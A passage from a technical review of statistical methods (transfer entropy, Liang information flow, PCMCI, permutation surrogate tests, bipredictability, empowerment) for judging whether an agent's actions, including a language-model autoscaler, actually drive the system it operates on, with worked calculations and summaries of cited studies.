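This term would pick up the random errors in Buiter's model. But it is symmetric, so the analyst needs other evidence that the action came before the reading.

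### A ceiling on transfer entropy

The zero for fixed policies is a special case of a general limit. Conditional mutual information is symmetric, so transfer entropy is also the amount by which the next reading reduces uncertainty about the action:

$$TE_{A\to S}=H\big(A_t\mid S_t^{(m)}\big)-H\big(A_t\mid S_t^{(m)},S_{t+1}\big)\;\le\;H\big(A_t\mid S_t^{(m)}\big)$$

If an agent chooses from a finite list of actions, the last term cannot be negative, so transfer entropy cannot exceed the uncertainty that remains about the action once the past of S is known. With several past actions, the limit is the remaining uncertainty about all of them together.

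Suppose an agent runs a spare server whenever the site is slow and stops it whenever the site is fast, but does the opposite at random 1% of the time. The transfer entropy from the agent's actions to the site's speed is then at most about 0.08 bits, even if the server completely determines whether the next reading is fast. This limit is the same as the transfer entropy of the agent that flipped a setting in 1% of steps.

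The effect can still be detected when the ceiling is low. If the server raises the chance of a fast reading from 1/4 to 3/4, as in an earlier example, transfer entropy is about 0.008 bits, compared with 0.19 bits for an agent that ran the server at random half the time. At one reading every 15 seconds, a day's log contains about 58 departures from the rule. With two possible readings and two possible actions, the estimate from such a log would average about 0.00025 bits if the server had no effect, so 0.008 bits would be highly significant. As with the flipping agents, the lower value does not mean that the server has a smaller effect.

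Random choice raises the ceiling. A language model usually draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so the same readings can lead to different actions. If it picks one of two actions 90% of the time, the ceiling is 0.47 bits. Randomness in the wording raises the ceiling only if it changes the action. A model set to always pick the most probable token has a ceiling near zero if the monitor records everything the model reads. If the random draw affects the system only through the action, it works like a small experiment with deliberately randomised actions.

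Inputs that the monitor doesn't record also raise the ceiling. For example, the autoscaling agent of Bai and colleagues receives request rates as well as response times, so part of its behaviour looks random to someone who has only the response times. But request rates also directly affect the next response time, which makes them a confounder. Buiter describes the same problem in economic policy, where the government's actions can appear in a test to have predictive power that actually comes from information only the government has.

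The following calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose traffic $Z$ varies at random from step to step, and the agent sees it but the monitor does not. Without the agent, the next reading would be $Z$ plus noise with the same variance as $Z$. In each case, the agent's action is proportional to $Z$, but the share of the traffic's effect that the action cancels varies.

| Share of traffic's effect cancelled | Correlation of action with next reading | Transfer entropy (nats) |
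|---|---|---|
| None (the action has no effect) | +0.71 | 0.35 |
| Half | +0.45 | 0.11 |
| All | 0 | 0 |
| One and a half times | −0.45 | 0.11 |

Transfer entropy is highest for the useless agent and zero for the perfect one, even though the perfect agent's actions are unpredictable from past readings and its maximum possible transfer entropy is high. An agent that overcorrects gets the same value as one that makes half the needed correction.

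Central banks may be a real example of the perfect agent. Rodríguez and Rowe (2002), in *Why U.S. Money does not Cause U.S. Output*, argue that if the Federal Reserve uses everything it knows to keep output on a steady path, only surprises will move output off that path, and nothing it knew beforehand, including its own policy, will predict them. Hong Kong ties its currency to the dollar, so it imports American monetary policy, which the Federal Reserve sets without regard to Hong Kong's economy. In 56 quarters of data from 1986 to 1999, Rodríguez and Rowe found that American policy Granger-caused Hong Kong's output but not American output.

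They advise caution because the sample is small and a version of the test that used only two series at a time gave weaker results. Confounding is also possible, since the Federal Reserve may react to news that also reaches Hong Kong through trade. Its policy would then predict Hong Kong's output without causing it. Still, the idea applies to agents. If an autoscaler's actions affect a second service that it doesn't monitor, their effect may be easier to see there than in the service it regulates.

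### Histories that are too short

Even with a fixed policy, transfer entropy can be positive if the analyst conditions on fewer past readings than the policy uses. The following discrete version of Kennaway's controller, again a new calculation, has traffic that keeps 90% of its deviation from one step to the next:

$$S_{t+1}=A_t+D_{t+1},\qquad A_t=A_{t-1}-0.5\,S_t,\qquad D_{t+1}=0.9\,D_t+w_{t+1}$$

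| Past readings in the condition | Transfer entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 |
| 20 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.004 |
| All | 0 |

These values are a poor guide to the strength of the effect. Forcing the action up by one unit would raise the next reading by one unit, but a regression of the next reading on the latest reading and the latest action gives the action a coefficient of only 0.1. A high action raises the next reading, but it also indicates that the disturbance has been low, which predicts a lower reading, and the two influences nearly cancel. In this model, the coefficient is the true effect multiplied by one minus the persistence of the traffic. If the traffic kept 50% of its deviation, the coefficient would be 0.5, even with the same agent and the same effect.

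A short history can also give the right answer. Suppose the agent with the processor cores reacts one step late, so that $A_t=0.02\,S_{t-1}$. With one past reading, transfer entropy is 0.087 nats, and the matching regression gives the correct saving of 20 ms per core. With two past readings, transfer entropy is zero. The shorter history works here because the site has no memory beyond one step, so any dependence on the older reading must come through the agent. But a site with a two-step memory and an agent that has no effect could produce the same log. The positive value is therefore evidence of an effect only if the operator knows how long the system's own memory is.

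### Identification under feedback

Control engineers study this problem as closed-loop identification, which uses data recorded while a controller is running to estimate how a system responds. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10*, gives two reasons it is harder than ordinary identification. The controller's input to the system depends on past noise, which biases many standard methods, including correlation analysis. The data may also contain too little information to single out one model, as with the three explanations of the processor-core log.

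Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, proves that a linear system of the same form as the processor-core example has no unique solution under one fixed rule, but does have one if the controller switches between two rules. Suppose the operator halves the agent's response, from 0.02 to 0.01 cores per millisecond. The site then keeps 70% of a slowdown at each step instead of 50%. If $a$ is the share that it would keep without the agent and $b$ is the effect of one core, the two periods give

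$$a+0.02\,b=0.5,\qquad a+0.01\,b=0.7$$

The only solution is $a=0.9$ and $b=-20$, which are the true values. Transfer entropy within either period is still zero, so the information comes entirely from comparing the periods. A software update that changes an agent's policy could provide such a comparison without extra work, if nothing else about the site changed at the same time.

The other standard remedy is to add an outside signal that moves the actions and is unrelated to the disturbances, such as small random changes to the response-time target. Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, use such a signal as an instrument, meaning a source of variation that reaches the system only through the action. In its simplest form, with $r$ for the added signal, the estimate is

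$$\text{effect}=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(S,r)}{\mathrm{cov}(A,r)}$$

with each covariance taken at a suitable lag. The disturbances drop out because they are uncorrelated with $r$. In a simulated loop with a true effect of +1, ordinary regression gave −0.125, which has the wrong sign, while the instrument gave 0.990.

Desai and colleagues also prove that, under an integrating controller, the long-run level of the controlled quantity carries no information about the system, because it always equals the target. Hourly averages of response time would therefore be a poor record. The useful information is in the short-term fluctuations and the agent's actions.

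A closed-loop record can sometimes identify a linear system without a deliberate signal. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) gives conditions under which this is possible, and shows that a sufficiently varied signal works even when those conditions fail. For example, the record is enough for the agent that reacts one step late, but only because the analyst already knows the form of the system. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) likewise concludes that identifiability depends on prior knowledge of the system and controller and on which inputs the analyst can vary.

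When something besides past readings also moves the actions, the analyst doesn't need to know the controller's rule. This helps when the controller is a language model, which has no simple rule. Enqvist recommends fitting a model directly to the recorded actions and readings, with a flexible description of the noise. In an example with 10,000 samples and a varying target, a model with too simple a description of the noise was biased, while a regression on 50 past readings and 100 past actions was fairly accurate. Granger's test with long histories uses the same kind of regression. Feedback therefore doesn't rule out lagged measures, as long as the actions have this outside variation and the histories are long enough.

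Kennaway suggests disturbing the system, but not the agent, in a way that should change some quantity, then checking whether that quantity stays steady while something else changes to compensate. For example, an operator could send artificial traffic to the site. If response time barely changes while the number of servers rises, the agent is probably holding response time steady. The disturbance has to be small and slow enough for the agent to handle, and the operator has to measure more than the regulated quantity. In Kennaway's example, a candle placed near a thermostat doesn't warm the thermostat but makes the rest of the room colder.

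## Simulations in which the true influence is known

In a simulation, the programmer decides which series influences which, so an analyst can count the real links a method misses and the false ones it reports. An analyst cannot do this with a live website's log, because the true links are unknown. Kennaway's controller was such a simulation, but Kennaway built it to make correlation fail. Testing several methods on several systems is fairer, although any method will do best on systems that satisfy its assumptions.

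### Liang's flow, PCMCI and correlation compared

*A comparison of two causal methods in the context of climate analyses* (Docquier, Di Capua and colleagues, 2024) applies correlation, the multivariate linear version of Liang's flow and an algorithm called PCMCI (Peter and Clark momentary conditional independence) to four artificial models. PCMCI searches for links using a chosen measure of dependence, in this case partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two quantities after a linear regression has removed the influence of others.

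For each series, PCMCI starts with all the past values, of any series, that correlate with its present value. It recomputes each correlation while holding the strongest other candidate fixed, then the two strongest, and so on, and drops candidates whose correlation disappears. The remaining candidates are that series' provisional causes. In the second stage, PCMCI tests every pair again to see whether a past value of one series still correlates with the present value of the other when the provisional causes of both are held fixed. In a server log, the provisional causes of an action would include the readings that prompted it. If those readings fully determine the action, PCMCI will find no effect, for the same reason that transfer entropy finds none.

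The first and simplest model has two noisy series that each return to their average, and one influences the other. The second is the six-series system with seven links from Liang's 2021 paper. The third has nine series and nine links, with nonlinear dynamics and delays of one to four steps. The fourth, which Docquier and colleagues did not score, is the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model of convection with three variables. The table counts each direction of a pair separately.

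| Model | Real links | Pairs without a link | Correlation | Liang flow | PCMCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two series | 1 | 1 | 1 found, 1 spurious | 1 found, 0 spurious | 0 found, 0 spurious |
| Six series | 7 | 23 | 7 found, 23 spurious | 7 found, 0 spurious | 7 found, 0 spurious |
| Nine series, no lags | 9 | 63 | 9 found, 25 spurious | 8 found, 13 spurious | – |
| Nine series, with lags | 9 | 63 | 9 found, 46 spurious | 9 found, 5 spurious | 9 found, 4 spurious |

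Liang had already used the first two models to validate the measure, so only the nine-series model was a new test. Correlation was bound to do badly because it has no direction, so every one-way link also counts as a spurious link in reverse. The records were also about a million steps long, and at that length any correlation above 0.002 is statistically significant. An operator taking one reading every 15 seconds would need almost six months to collect that many.

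Liang's flow does not search over lags as PCMCI does, so for the nine-series model Docquier and colleagues added copies of each series shifted by one, two and three steps, making 36 series in all. Three shifts are enough for a four-step delay because the estimator already spans one step. This recovered the missing link and cut the spurious ones from 13 to 5. The spurious links all had shares below 0.4%, while the weakest real link had 0.68% and the others more than 3%. A cut-off at 0.5% would have kept every real link and removed every spurious one, but an analyst who didn't know the true links wouldn't know to put it there.

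PCMCI missed the link in the two-series model because the readings were too close together. It found the link when Docquier and colleagues kept only every hundredth step. PCMCI holds the driving series' own past fixed, which leaves only that series' latest random movement. A new calculation suggests that, at the original spacing, this movement was too weakly correlated with the other series to detect. The partial correlation is about 0.0005, while chance alone typically produces 0.001 in a million steps. With every hundredth step, the partial correlation is about 0.045, and chance typically produces 0.01. PCMCI could miss an agent's effect in the same way if a monitor takes readings much faster than the system responds.

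The Lorenz equations contain five links between different variables, three of which involve $z$. Liang's flow found only the two links between $x$ and $y$. PCMCI also found links in both directions between $y$ and $z$, but with strengths very close to zero. Both methods were linear, but $z$ depends on the product of $x$ and $y$. When Docquier and colleagues replaced $x$ with its square, both methods found strong links in both directions between $x^2$ and $z$. The equation for $x$ doesn't contain $z$, so the link from $z$ to $x^2$ is at best an indirect influence through $y$.

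As in Liang's own test of the six-series system, the record included every cause. Docquier and colleagues also didn't test transfer entropy.

### Influence that depends on the state of the system

An agent may affect a system only some of the time. For example, an extra server might help only in heavy traffic. Martínez-Sánchez and Lozano-Durán (2025) built two systems of this kind in *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery*. In one, the first variable determines the second's next value whenever the first is positive, and otherwise the second depends on its own past. In the other, whether the first variable influences the second depends on the second's next value.

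Martínez-Sánchez and Lozano-Durán tried five methods that estimate influence moment by moment: three versions of transfer entropy, a local form of Granger causality and a time-varying form of Liang's flow. None consistently showed the built-in pattern. The time-varying Liang flow gave no clear evidence of it in either system, with estimation windows of 30 to 150 readings. They suggest that this method failed because it assumes linear, Gaussian behavior, and that a method which tracks gradually changing covariances may miss abrupt switches.

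A simpler reason may be that the first variable is a random draw from a normal distribution. If each draw is independent of the last, the Liang flow is zero, as it was for the agent that acts at random. Martínez-Sánchez and Lozano-Durán also stress that the five methods were not designed for this task, and they chose the two systems to validate their own method. The result is a reason not to read a time-varying flow as a record of when an agent affected the system, but it doesn't show that the flow fails on average over a long log.

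### Slow sampling, delays and noise with memory

Liang's estimator assumes that almost no time passes between readings. *Quantitative causality analysis with coarsely sampled time series* (Liang, 2023) tested it with longer gaps by removing readings from a record of the two-series model that Docquier and colleagues later used. Each series takes about one unit of time to return to its average, and the true information flow is 0.11 nats per unit of time.

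| Time between readings | Flow in the true direction | Flow in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.110 ± 0.051 | −0.002 ± 0.056 |
| 0.1 | 0.090 ± 0.048 | −0.011 ± 0.053 |
| 0.3 | 0.055 ± 0.036 | −0.008 ± 0.038 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 ± 0.034 | −0.015 ± 0.034 |

The method found the right direction at every spacing, but its estimate of the flow fell by half. Part of the fall was due to chance, because the formula gives 0.082 at a spacing of 0.3 and 0.067 at 0.5 for an unlimited record. Liang corrects for the spacing by estimating the matrix that maps each reading to the next and taking its matrix logarithm, which recovers the continuous rates of change. This raised the two lowest estimates to 0.082 and 0.098.

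Chaotic systems were harder. Liang simulated two Rössler oscillators, one driving the other. The original estimator worked well with readings up to 0.01 time units apart and grew more biased beyond that. At about 20 readings per cycle, it failed when the oscillators were nearly synchronised. The matrix-logarithm version also failed in that case, though it gave the right direction when the oscillators were not synchronised. At the widest spacing, that version did worse than the original.

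A long delay between cause and effect can also reduce the flow to almost nothing. *Information Flow Rate for Cross-Correlated Stochastic Processes* (Hristopulos, 2024) analyses and simulates a series that copies another after a delay and adds its own fluctuations. The flow depends on the delay relative to the correlation time, which is roughly how long a signal's values stay related. If the added fluctuations have 80% of the amplitude of the copied signal, the formula for smooth signals gives a peak flow of 0.64 nats per correlation time when the delay is a little over a third of the correlation time. The flow falls to 0.18 at a delay of one correlation time and below 0.001 at two. If an agent's actions stay similar for about a minute and the servers take two minutes to start, there would be almost no measured flow. Shifting the action series by part of the delay would restore it.

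For smooth signals, Hristopulos also found that the flows in the two directions are equal in size and opposite in sign, even though the influence runs only one way. An analyst who followed Liang's rule that any nonzero flow is causal would report a reverse link as strong as the real one. The estimator assumes noise without memory, which makes series jagged, so smooth signals violate that assumption. When Hristopulos simulated jagged signals with equal correlation times, the reverse flow was close to zero. Response times averaged over several minutes would be closer to the smooth case.

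*A Liang-Kleeman Causality Analysis based on Linear Inverse Modeling* allows for noise with memory when it estimates information flows between sea temperatures in the Pacific and Indian Oceans. The estimated flows were stronger than under the usual assumption of noise without memory, especially in a part of the eastern Pacific where the estimated memory was more than two months. In general, the choice of noise model can even change the sign of a flow calculated from the same data. Nobody knows the true flows between the oceans, so this comparison does not show which version is more accurate.

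### How a surrogate test works

The shuffled data that analysts use to correct the bias of transfer entropy also provide a significance test. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examined the most common form of this surrogate test:

1. Compute the transfer entropy from the action series to the system series.
2. Put the actions in random order, leave the system series as it is, and compute the transfer entropy again.
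3. Repeat the shuffle until there are 200 shuffled values.
4. Report a link if at most 9 of the 200 shuffled values equal or exceed the original.

If there is no link and every ordering of the actions was equally likely, the original value is equally likely to take any rank among the 201 values. The test then reports a false link 10 times in 201, or 4.98% of the time. This rate is not guaranteed for an agent whose behaviour changes during the log, because its early actions differ systematically from its late ones, which makes some orderings more likely than others.

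### Learning agents that never met

Papadopoulos and Psannis measured how much this matters with agents that learn by trial and error. In their first game, a social dilemma, each agent repeatedly chooses whether to contribute to a common pool and sees only how many agents contributed in the previous round. In the second, a coordination game, agents advance along a corridor, and their reward depends on how many arrive together. Most of the agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation.

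To explore, each learner at first chose every action at random. The share of random actions then fell steadily to 2% at round 7,823 and stayed there until the run ended at round 12,000. Papadopoulos and Psannis repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. For each seed they simulated six separate runs, took one learner from each and formed 20 ordered pairs, which made 2,000 pairs per game. The two agents in a pair came from different runs, so neither could have influenced the other and every reported link was false.

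The surrogate test reported a link for all 2,000 pairs in the social dilemma and for 1,999 of 2,000 in the coordination game. When Papadopoulos and Psannis discarded the first 8,000 rounds, the rates fell to 3.05% and 11.8%. The 3.05% is below the expected 4.98% because the trained agents took the rarer action only about once in 100 rounds, and the test seldom reports a link when a series varies so little. For random series with the same proportions of actions, the rate was 2.65%.

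The lower sensitivity of tests on shorter records doesn't explain the drop. In the first 4,000 rounds alone, the false-positive rate was 99.5% in the social dilemma and 99.0% in the coordination game. In the last 4,000 rounds, an equally long record, the rates were 3.05% and 11.8%.

The false links also had a non-negligible median transfer entropy of 0.012 bits, compared with 0.00014 bits for the same pairs after training. In a separate set of runs, in which agents did influence one another through the count of contributors, some real links were weaker than the median false link. A cut-off high enough to remove every false link would also have removed 21.7% of the real ones.

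### Why unrelated but drifting series look linked

Suppose an agent runs a spare server in 80% of the steps one week and, after an update, in only 20% the next. Meanwhile, an engineer repairs a database, and the share of slow readings falls from 80% to 20%. Suppose also that the server has no effect on the readings, and that within each week the actions and readings are independent of each other and from step to step.

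In the combined log, a step with the spare server running probably comes from the first week, when the site was usually slow. The action therefore helps predict a slow reading by indicating the week. It adds information beyond the latest reading, which indicates the week imperfectly. The transfer entropy from the actions to the readings is 0.049 bits. Shuffling the actions across both weeks removes their connection to the week and reduces the transfer entropy to about zero, so 0.049 bits looks highly significant by comparison.

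The other measures are wrong in the same way. The same-time and lagged correlations are both 0.36, and Liang's linear estimator gives a flow of 0.095 nats per step from the server to the site, a share of about 8%. Shuffling the actions separately within each week corrects the surrogate test. The shuffled logs then keep the difference between the weeks, so their transfer entropy is also about 0.049 bits and the original log's value is no longer unusual.

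Papadopoulos and Psannis confirmed the mechanism with simulated coin tosses that involved no agents or games. The test linked all 2,000 pairs of independent series when the probability of heads fell from 50% to 2.1% over the record, and 5.8% of pairs when the probability stayed constant at the same average. It also falsely linked every pair in which one probability rose while the other fell, and 73% of pairs in which the probabilities rose and fell slowly and irregularly.

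The false-positive rate stayed at 100% when each learner's exploration had its own starting point or its own rate of decline. Fixing exploration at 2% from the first round cut the false-positive rate to 23.5%, which is still far too high, presumably because the learners' behaviour also changed as they learned. For learners that used a neural network instead of a table, the rate with fixed exploration was 44%. A learner can therefore produce false links even without a scheduled change in its behaviour.

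### Remedies

Discarding the training period removes two thirds of each run and still leaves too many false links in the coordination game. Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend keeping the whole record and changing the shuffle instead. They divided the 12,000 rounds into 32 blocks of 375 and shuffled the source's actions only within each block. Behaviour changes little within a block, so the shuffled series drifts almost exactly as the original does but loses any step-by-step link.

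Another analysis conditioned on training time by adding the block number to the forecaster's inputs. The test again shuffled within blocks. The table gives the rates of false links.

| Test | Social dilemma, one learner per run | Coordination game, four learners per run | Social dilemma, four learners per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run, ordinary shuffle | 100% | 99.95% | – |
| Training period discarded | 3.05% | 11.8% | 8.20% |
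| Whole run, shuffle within blocks | 5.25% | 5.50% | 9.80% |
| Whole run, conditioning on training time | 5.05% | 8.55% | 20.25% |

Shuffling within blocks brought the rate close to the expected 4.98% in both of the original games. The last column comes from a further check, made because the social dilemma had one learner per run and the coordination game had four, so the number of learners might have caused the difference between them. When Papadopoulos and Psannis put four learners into the social dilemma, all three remedies gave too many false links. Only 43.7% of the learners' series were stable after the training period on a standard test for drift, compared with 95.7% when there was one learner. Lingering drift is probably part of the explanation, but not all of it, because discarding the training period worked less well in the coordination game even though its series were somewhat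 more stable, at 56.8%. Papadopoulos and Psannis have not identified what keeps the agents' behaviour changing.

Several alternatives did not solve the problem. Shifting the whole source series by a random time moves the drift out of place, and the false-positive rates were still 100% and 98.2%. Conditioning on one or two other drifting agents left the rate at 100%. Using the change in each action instead of the action itself lowered it to 5.0%, but this tests a different question, whether changes in one series predict changes in the other.

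A test that never reports a link would also report no false ones, so Papadopoulos and Psannis added real links of known strength to the same pairs of agents. They made the second agent copy the first one's previous action with a small probability. The table shows how often each test reported a link in the social dilemma, with 200 pairs per row.

| Probability of copying | Ordinary shuffle | Training discarded | Conditioning on training time | Shuffle within blocks |
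|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no link) | 100% | 4.5% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 100% | 15.5% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| 2% | 100% | 26.5% | 21.0% | 39.5% |
| 4% | 100% | 48.5% | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| 8% | 100% | 82.0% | 98.0% | 100% |

The ordinary test reports a link in every case, so its result is uninformative. At a copying probability of 4%, shuffling within blocks detected 82.5% of the links, while conditioning on training time detected 58.0%. In the coordination game, the figures were 89.0% and 61.0%. Comparing block shuffling with discarding the training period is less fair, because trained agents rarely vary their actions, so a copied action carries less information. Even the best test missed most links when the copying probability was 2% or lower, so failing to find a link in 12,000 rounds is weak evidence that there is none.

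The copied actions took effect one round later, which suits a test for fast effects. Papadopoulos and Psannis also put two learners in a match with three agents that ignored their observations and contributed less and less over time. These agents influenced the learners through the number of contributors. The method that discards the training period detected 57.5% of those links, while the method that shuffles within blocks detected 43.2%. Most of the influence was part of the slow decline, so the shuffled series still contained much of it.

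Shuffling within blocks also fails if behaviour changes too fast. When the simulated coins' probabilities changed appreciably within each block, it produced false links for 31.75% of pairs. In the social dilemma with one learner per run, the false-link rate was acceptable with any number of blocks from 16 to 256, but 78% with only four.

### An agent whose behaviour changes during monitoring

Papadopoulos and Psannis used small learners with two possible actions, so applying their results to a deployed language-model agent is an extrapolation. It seems reasonable because the false links appeared even in coin tosses, without any agents. An agent's behaviour can change because it learns, because its notes accumulate, or because someone updates its model or instructions. Response times can drift for unrelated reasons, such as growing traffic or a new software release. If both change during the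 period a log covers, an ordinary surrogate test may wrongly indicate that the agent drives the system.

If traffic varies over the day, even an agent with a fixed policy acts differently at noon and at midnight, and response times follow the same daily cycle. An operator who shuffled actions across a whole day would make the same mistake as with the learners. Blocks would have to be short enough that traffic is roughly constant within each one, perhaps an hour or less, but long enough to contain the agent's effect. If the effect takes a day to develop, no block length meets both conditions.

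Shuffling within blocks also discards evidence if a change in the agent caused the drift. For example, if the site became faster because an update improved the agent, the shuffled logs keep the difference between the two periods, so the test does not count it as evidence. Yet that difference can be the most useful evidence in the log, as in Pelckmans's comparison of two policies.

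## Measurements on robots, trained controllers and language-model agents

Tests on robots and language-model agents usually lack the known correct answer that simple simulated series provide. Physics simulators are a partial exception, because the analyst can check whether a robot was close enough to an object to move it.

### A robot arm and an object

Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, used simulated robots to test a measure of when an agent can influence an object. For each state $s$, they calculate the conditional mutual information between the action and the object's next position:

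$$C(s)=I(S';A\mid S=s)$$

$S'$ is the next state of the object. The measure resembles transfer entropy with one past action, but it conditions on the whole current state instead of only the object's past. To estimate it, they train a neural network to predict the object's next position from the state and the action. They then give the network many random actions for the same state. If the object is out of the arm's reach, the predictions barely differ and $C$ is close to zero. A predictable policy pushes transfer entropy towards zero, but it doesn't have this effect on $C$, because the actions given to the network are random. The network still needs training data in which the agent took different actions in similar states.

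In one task, the agent slides an object along a line by bumping into it, and the simulator supplies the true label for whether the agent has influence in each state. In the other, an arm picks up an object, and Seitzer and colleagues approximated that label from how far the arm can move in one step. They scored each method by how often it ranks a state with influence above one without, so guessing scores 0.5. Their measure scored 1.00 and 0.97 on the two tasks. A detector based on physical contact scored 0.89 and 0.79, and one based on a neural network's attention weights scored 0.42 and 0.46.

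This is good evidence that conditional mutual information can detect an effect of actions when the record contains the full state, but correlation was not among the baselines. The measure also depends on the situation, not on which action the agent took. An arm that moves away from an object within its reach counts as influencing it, because a different action would have moved the object.

### Bipredictability as an alarm

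Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, propose a measure for monitoring agents after deployment. All three work at Semarx Research, a company in Virginia. They call the measure bipredictability:

$$P=\frac{I(S,A;S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}$$

The measure is the information that the current observation $S$ and action $A$ together share with the next observation $S'$, divided by the sum of the three entropies. It cannot exceed 0.5, because the shared information is at most $H(S)+H(A)$ and also at most $H(S')$.

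Hafez and colleagues trained 21 controllers to run a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah, then stopped training and let each controller run for 50 episodes of about 1,000 steps. From the fifteenth episode on, they introduced one of eight disturbances: noise in the motor commands (three levels), noise in the observations (two levels), a push on the torso (two levels) or 10% stronger gravity. Testing each controller with each disturbance made 168 trials.

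They calculated P and three related quantities in windows of 300 steps: the uncertainty left in the outcome once the observation and action are known, the uncertainty left in the observation and action once the outcome is known, and the first minus the second. They counted a disturbance as detected in a trial if any of the four quantities moved more than three standard deviations from its undisturbed average in at least one window. They applied the same threshold to reward, the score the robot receives for the task at each step.

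| Signal | Trials detected | Median delay (windows) |
|---|---|---|
| P alone | 73.2% | 74 |
| Uncertainty about the outcome | 70.8% | 69 |
| Uncertainty about observation and action | 69.6% | 75 |
| Difference between the two | 69.0% | 67 |
| Any of the four | 89.3% | 42 |
| Reward | 44.0% | 184 |

A new window starts every 50 steps, so the delays of 42 and 184 windows are about 2,100 and 9,200 steps. Reward missed more than half of the trials, so its median delay can only describe the trials it detected, and the two medians cover different sets of trials.

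The comparison also did not match false-alarm rates, because four signals have four chances to cross the limit and reward has only one. About 36,000 steps followed the start of each disturbance, enough for 120 non-overlapping windows. If nothing had changed, a normally distributed signal would still have a 28% chance of crossing the limit in at least one of 120 independent windows, and the chance that at least one of four independent signals would do so is 73%. The four signals here are related, which lowers that figure, but the windows overlap, which raises it. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do a dedicated false-alarm analysis on undisturbed runs. Some of the 89.3% may therefore be false alarms that happened to follow a real disturbance. Comparing P alone with reward is fairer, and P still detected the disturbance in 73.2% of trials, against 44.0% for reward.

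Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) report the same detection rates in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, but add that they excluded five controllers with unstable baselines from the detection analysis. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the 168 trials, which require all 21 controllers.

Such an alarm shows that the statistical relation between observations, actions and outcomes has changed. That can be very useful to an operator, but it doesn't show that the actions drive the system. The experiment also didn't test whether correlation would have detected fewer disturbances. A monitor that tracked the correlation between each motor command and the next joint reading might have detected just as many.

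### What P leaves out

The companion paper contains the formula that makes the problem clear:

$$I(S,A;S')=I(S;S')+I(A;S'\mid S)$$

Hafez and colleagues describe the first term as the environment's passive predictability and the second as the agent's causal contribution. P is the sum of the two, so it can be high even when the agent has no effect on the system.

An agent that has no effect on a system can still have a higher P than the average for the trained HalfCheetah controllers, which is 0.33. Suppose a system is equally likely to be in any of eight states and always stays in the same one, so its entropy is 3 bits. The agent chooses between two actions at random, which adds 1 bit, but its actions don't affect the system. The next state also has 3 bits of entropy and is fully predictable from the current one, so the shared information is 3 bits and P is 3/(3+1+3), or 0.43. The table compares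 this case with others, including the agent from an earlier section that flips a setting.

| System | P | $I(A;S'\mid S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Eight states, no agent | 0.50 | – |
| Eight states, agent ignored | 0.43 | 0 bits |
| On/off setting, agent ignored | 0.33 | 0 bits |
| On/off setting, agent flips it half the time | 0.33 | 1 bit |

In the last two rows, P is the same for an agent that does nothing and an agent that completely controls whether the setting changes, but the conditional mutual information differs. Neither paper gives a value of $I(A;S'\mid S)$ for the trained controllers. The companion paper only states that it is above zero because actions influence outcomes.

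Hafez and colleagues interpret the gap between 0.33 and the ceiling of 0.5 as an "informational cost of agency". They compare against a simulated double pendulum, which has no agent and scores about 0.48. But the formula for an agent has three entropies in the divisor, one more than the formula for the pendulum. Adding a third entropy as large as each of the other two lowers P from 1/2 to 1/3 in a fully predictable system, whether or not the actions have any effect.

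The estimation method could produce the same number. If no combination of binned values occurs twice in a window of 300 steps, all three entropies and the shared information equal $\log_2 300$, or 8.2 bits, and P is exactly 1/3 for any system. Repeats could be rare, since even six quantities with three bins each allow 729 combinations. Hafez and colleagues leave a systematic check of bin numbers and window lengths to future work.

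The difference between the two uncertainties, which they write as $\Delta H$, has a simpler meaning than they give it. It reduces to

$$\Delta H=H(S'\mid S,A)-H(S,A\mid S')=H(S')-H(S,A)$$

In a steady run, S and S' have almost the same entropy, because one is the other shifted by a step. $\Delta H$ is then roughly $-H(A\mid S)$, which is minus the uncertainty about the action once the observation is known. The pendulum has no actions, so its value had to be about zero. The controllers' value of −0.56 means that about 0.56 bits of uncertainty about the action remained. As the section on feedback explains, this is also the most that the actions can have added to the prediction of the next observation, but it doesn't show that they added anything. The companion paper nevertheless lists a nonzero $\Delta H$ as one of three conditions for agency, though an agent acting at random would meet this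 condition even if its actions had no effect on the system.

Hafez and colleagues also calculated P for conversations between a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and three other models. They treated the small model's reply as the action and the other model's next message as the outcome. When they inserted contradictions, changes of topic or irrelevant remarks, P and $\Delta H$, calculated only from token frequencies, detected every type of disruption with every partner. This shows that the measures respond to sudden changes in the text, but not whether the small model's replies influenced what its partner wrote next.

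### Empowerment

Empowerment is the most an agent could influence its surroundings, whatever it actually does. For a single step, it is the conditional mutual information under the policy that makes it largest:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{\pi}\,I(A;S'\mid S=s)$$

An agent that can flip a setting has an empowerment of 1 bit, whether it flips the setting half the time, in 1% of steps or never. Its transfer entropy in those three cases is 1 bit, 0.08 bits and 0. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) likewise notes that empowerment concerns possible control and not necessarily useful behaviour. An operator could use empowerment to judge what an agent's permissions allow, but not to find out whether the agent caused a particular slowdown.

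The value also depends on whose model of the system the analyst uses. *Active Inference* (2026) simulates an agent that can go left, go right or visit a cue. The agent knows that one side holds cheese and the other a shock, but not which is which, so left and right look the same to it. It therefore has two distinguishable options, which gives 1 bit if the outcome of each is certain. After visiting the cue it has three, which gives 1.58 bits. The maze hasn't changed, so the increase reflects only what the agent knows.

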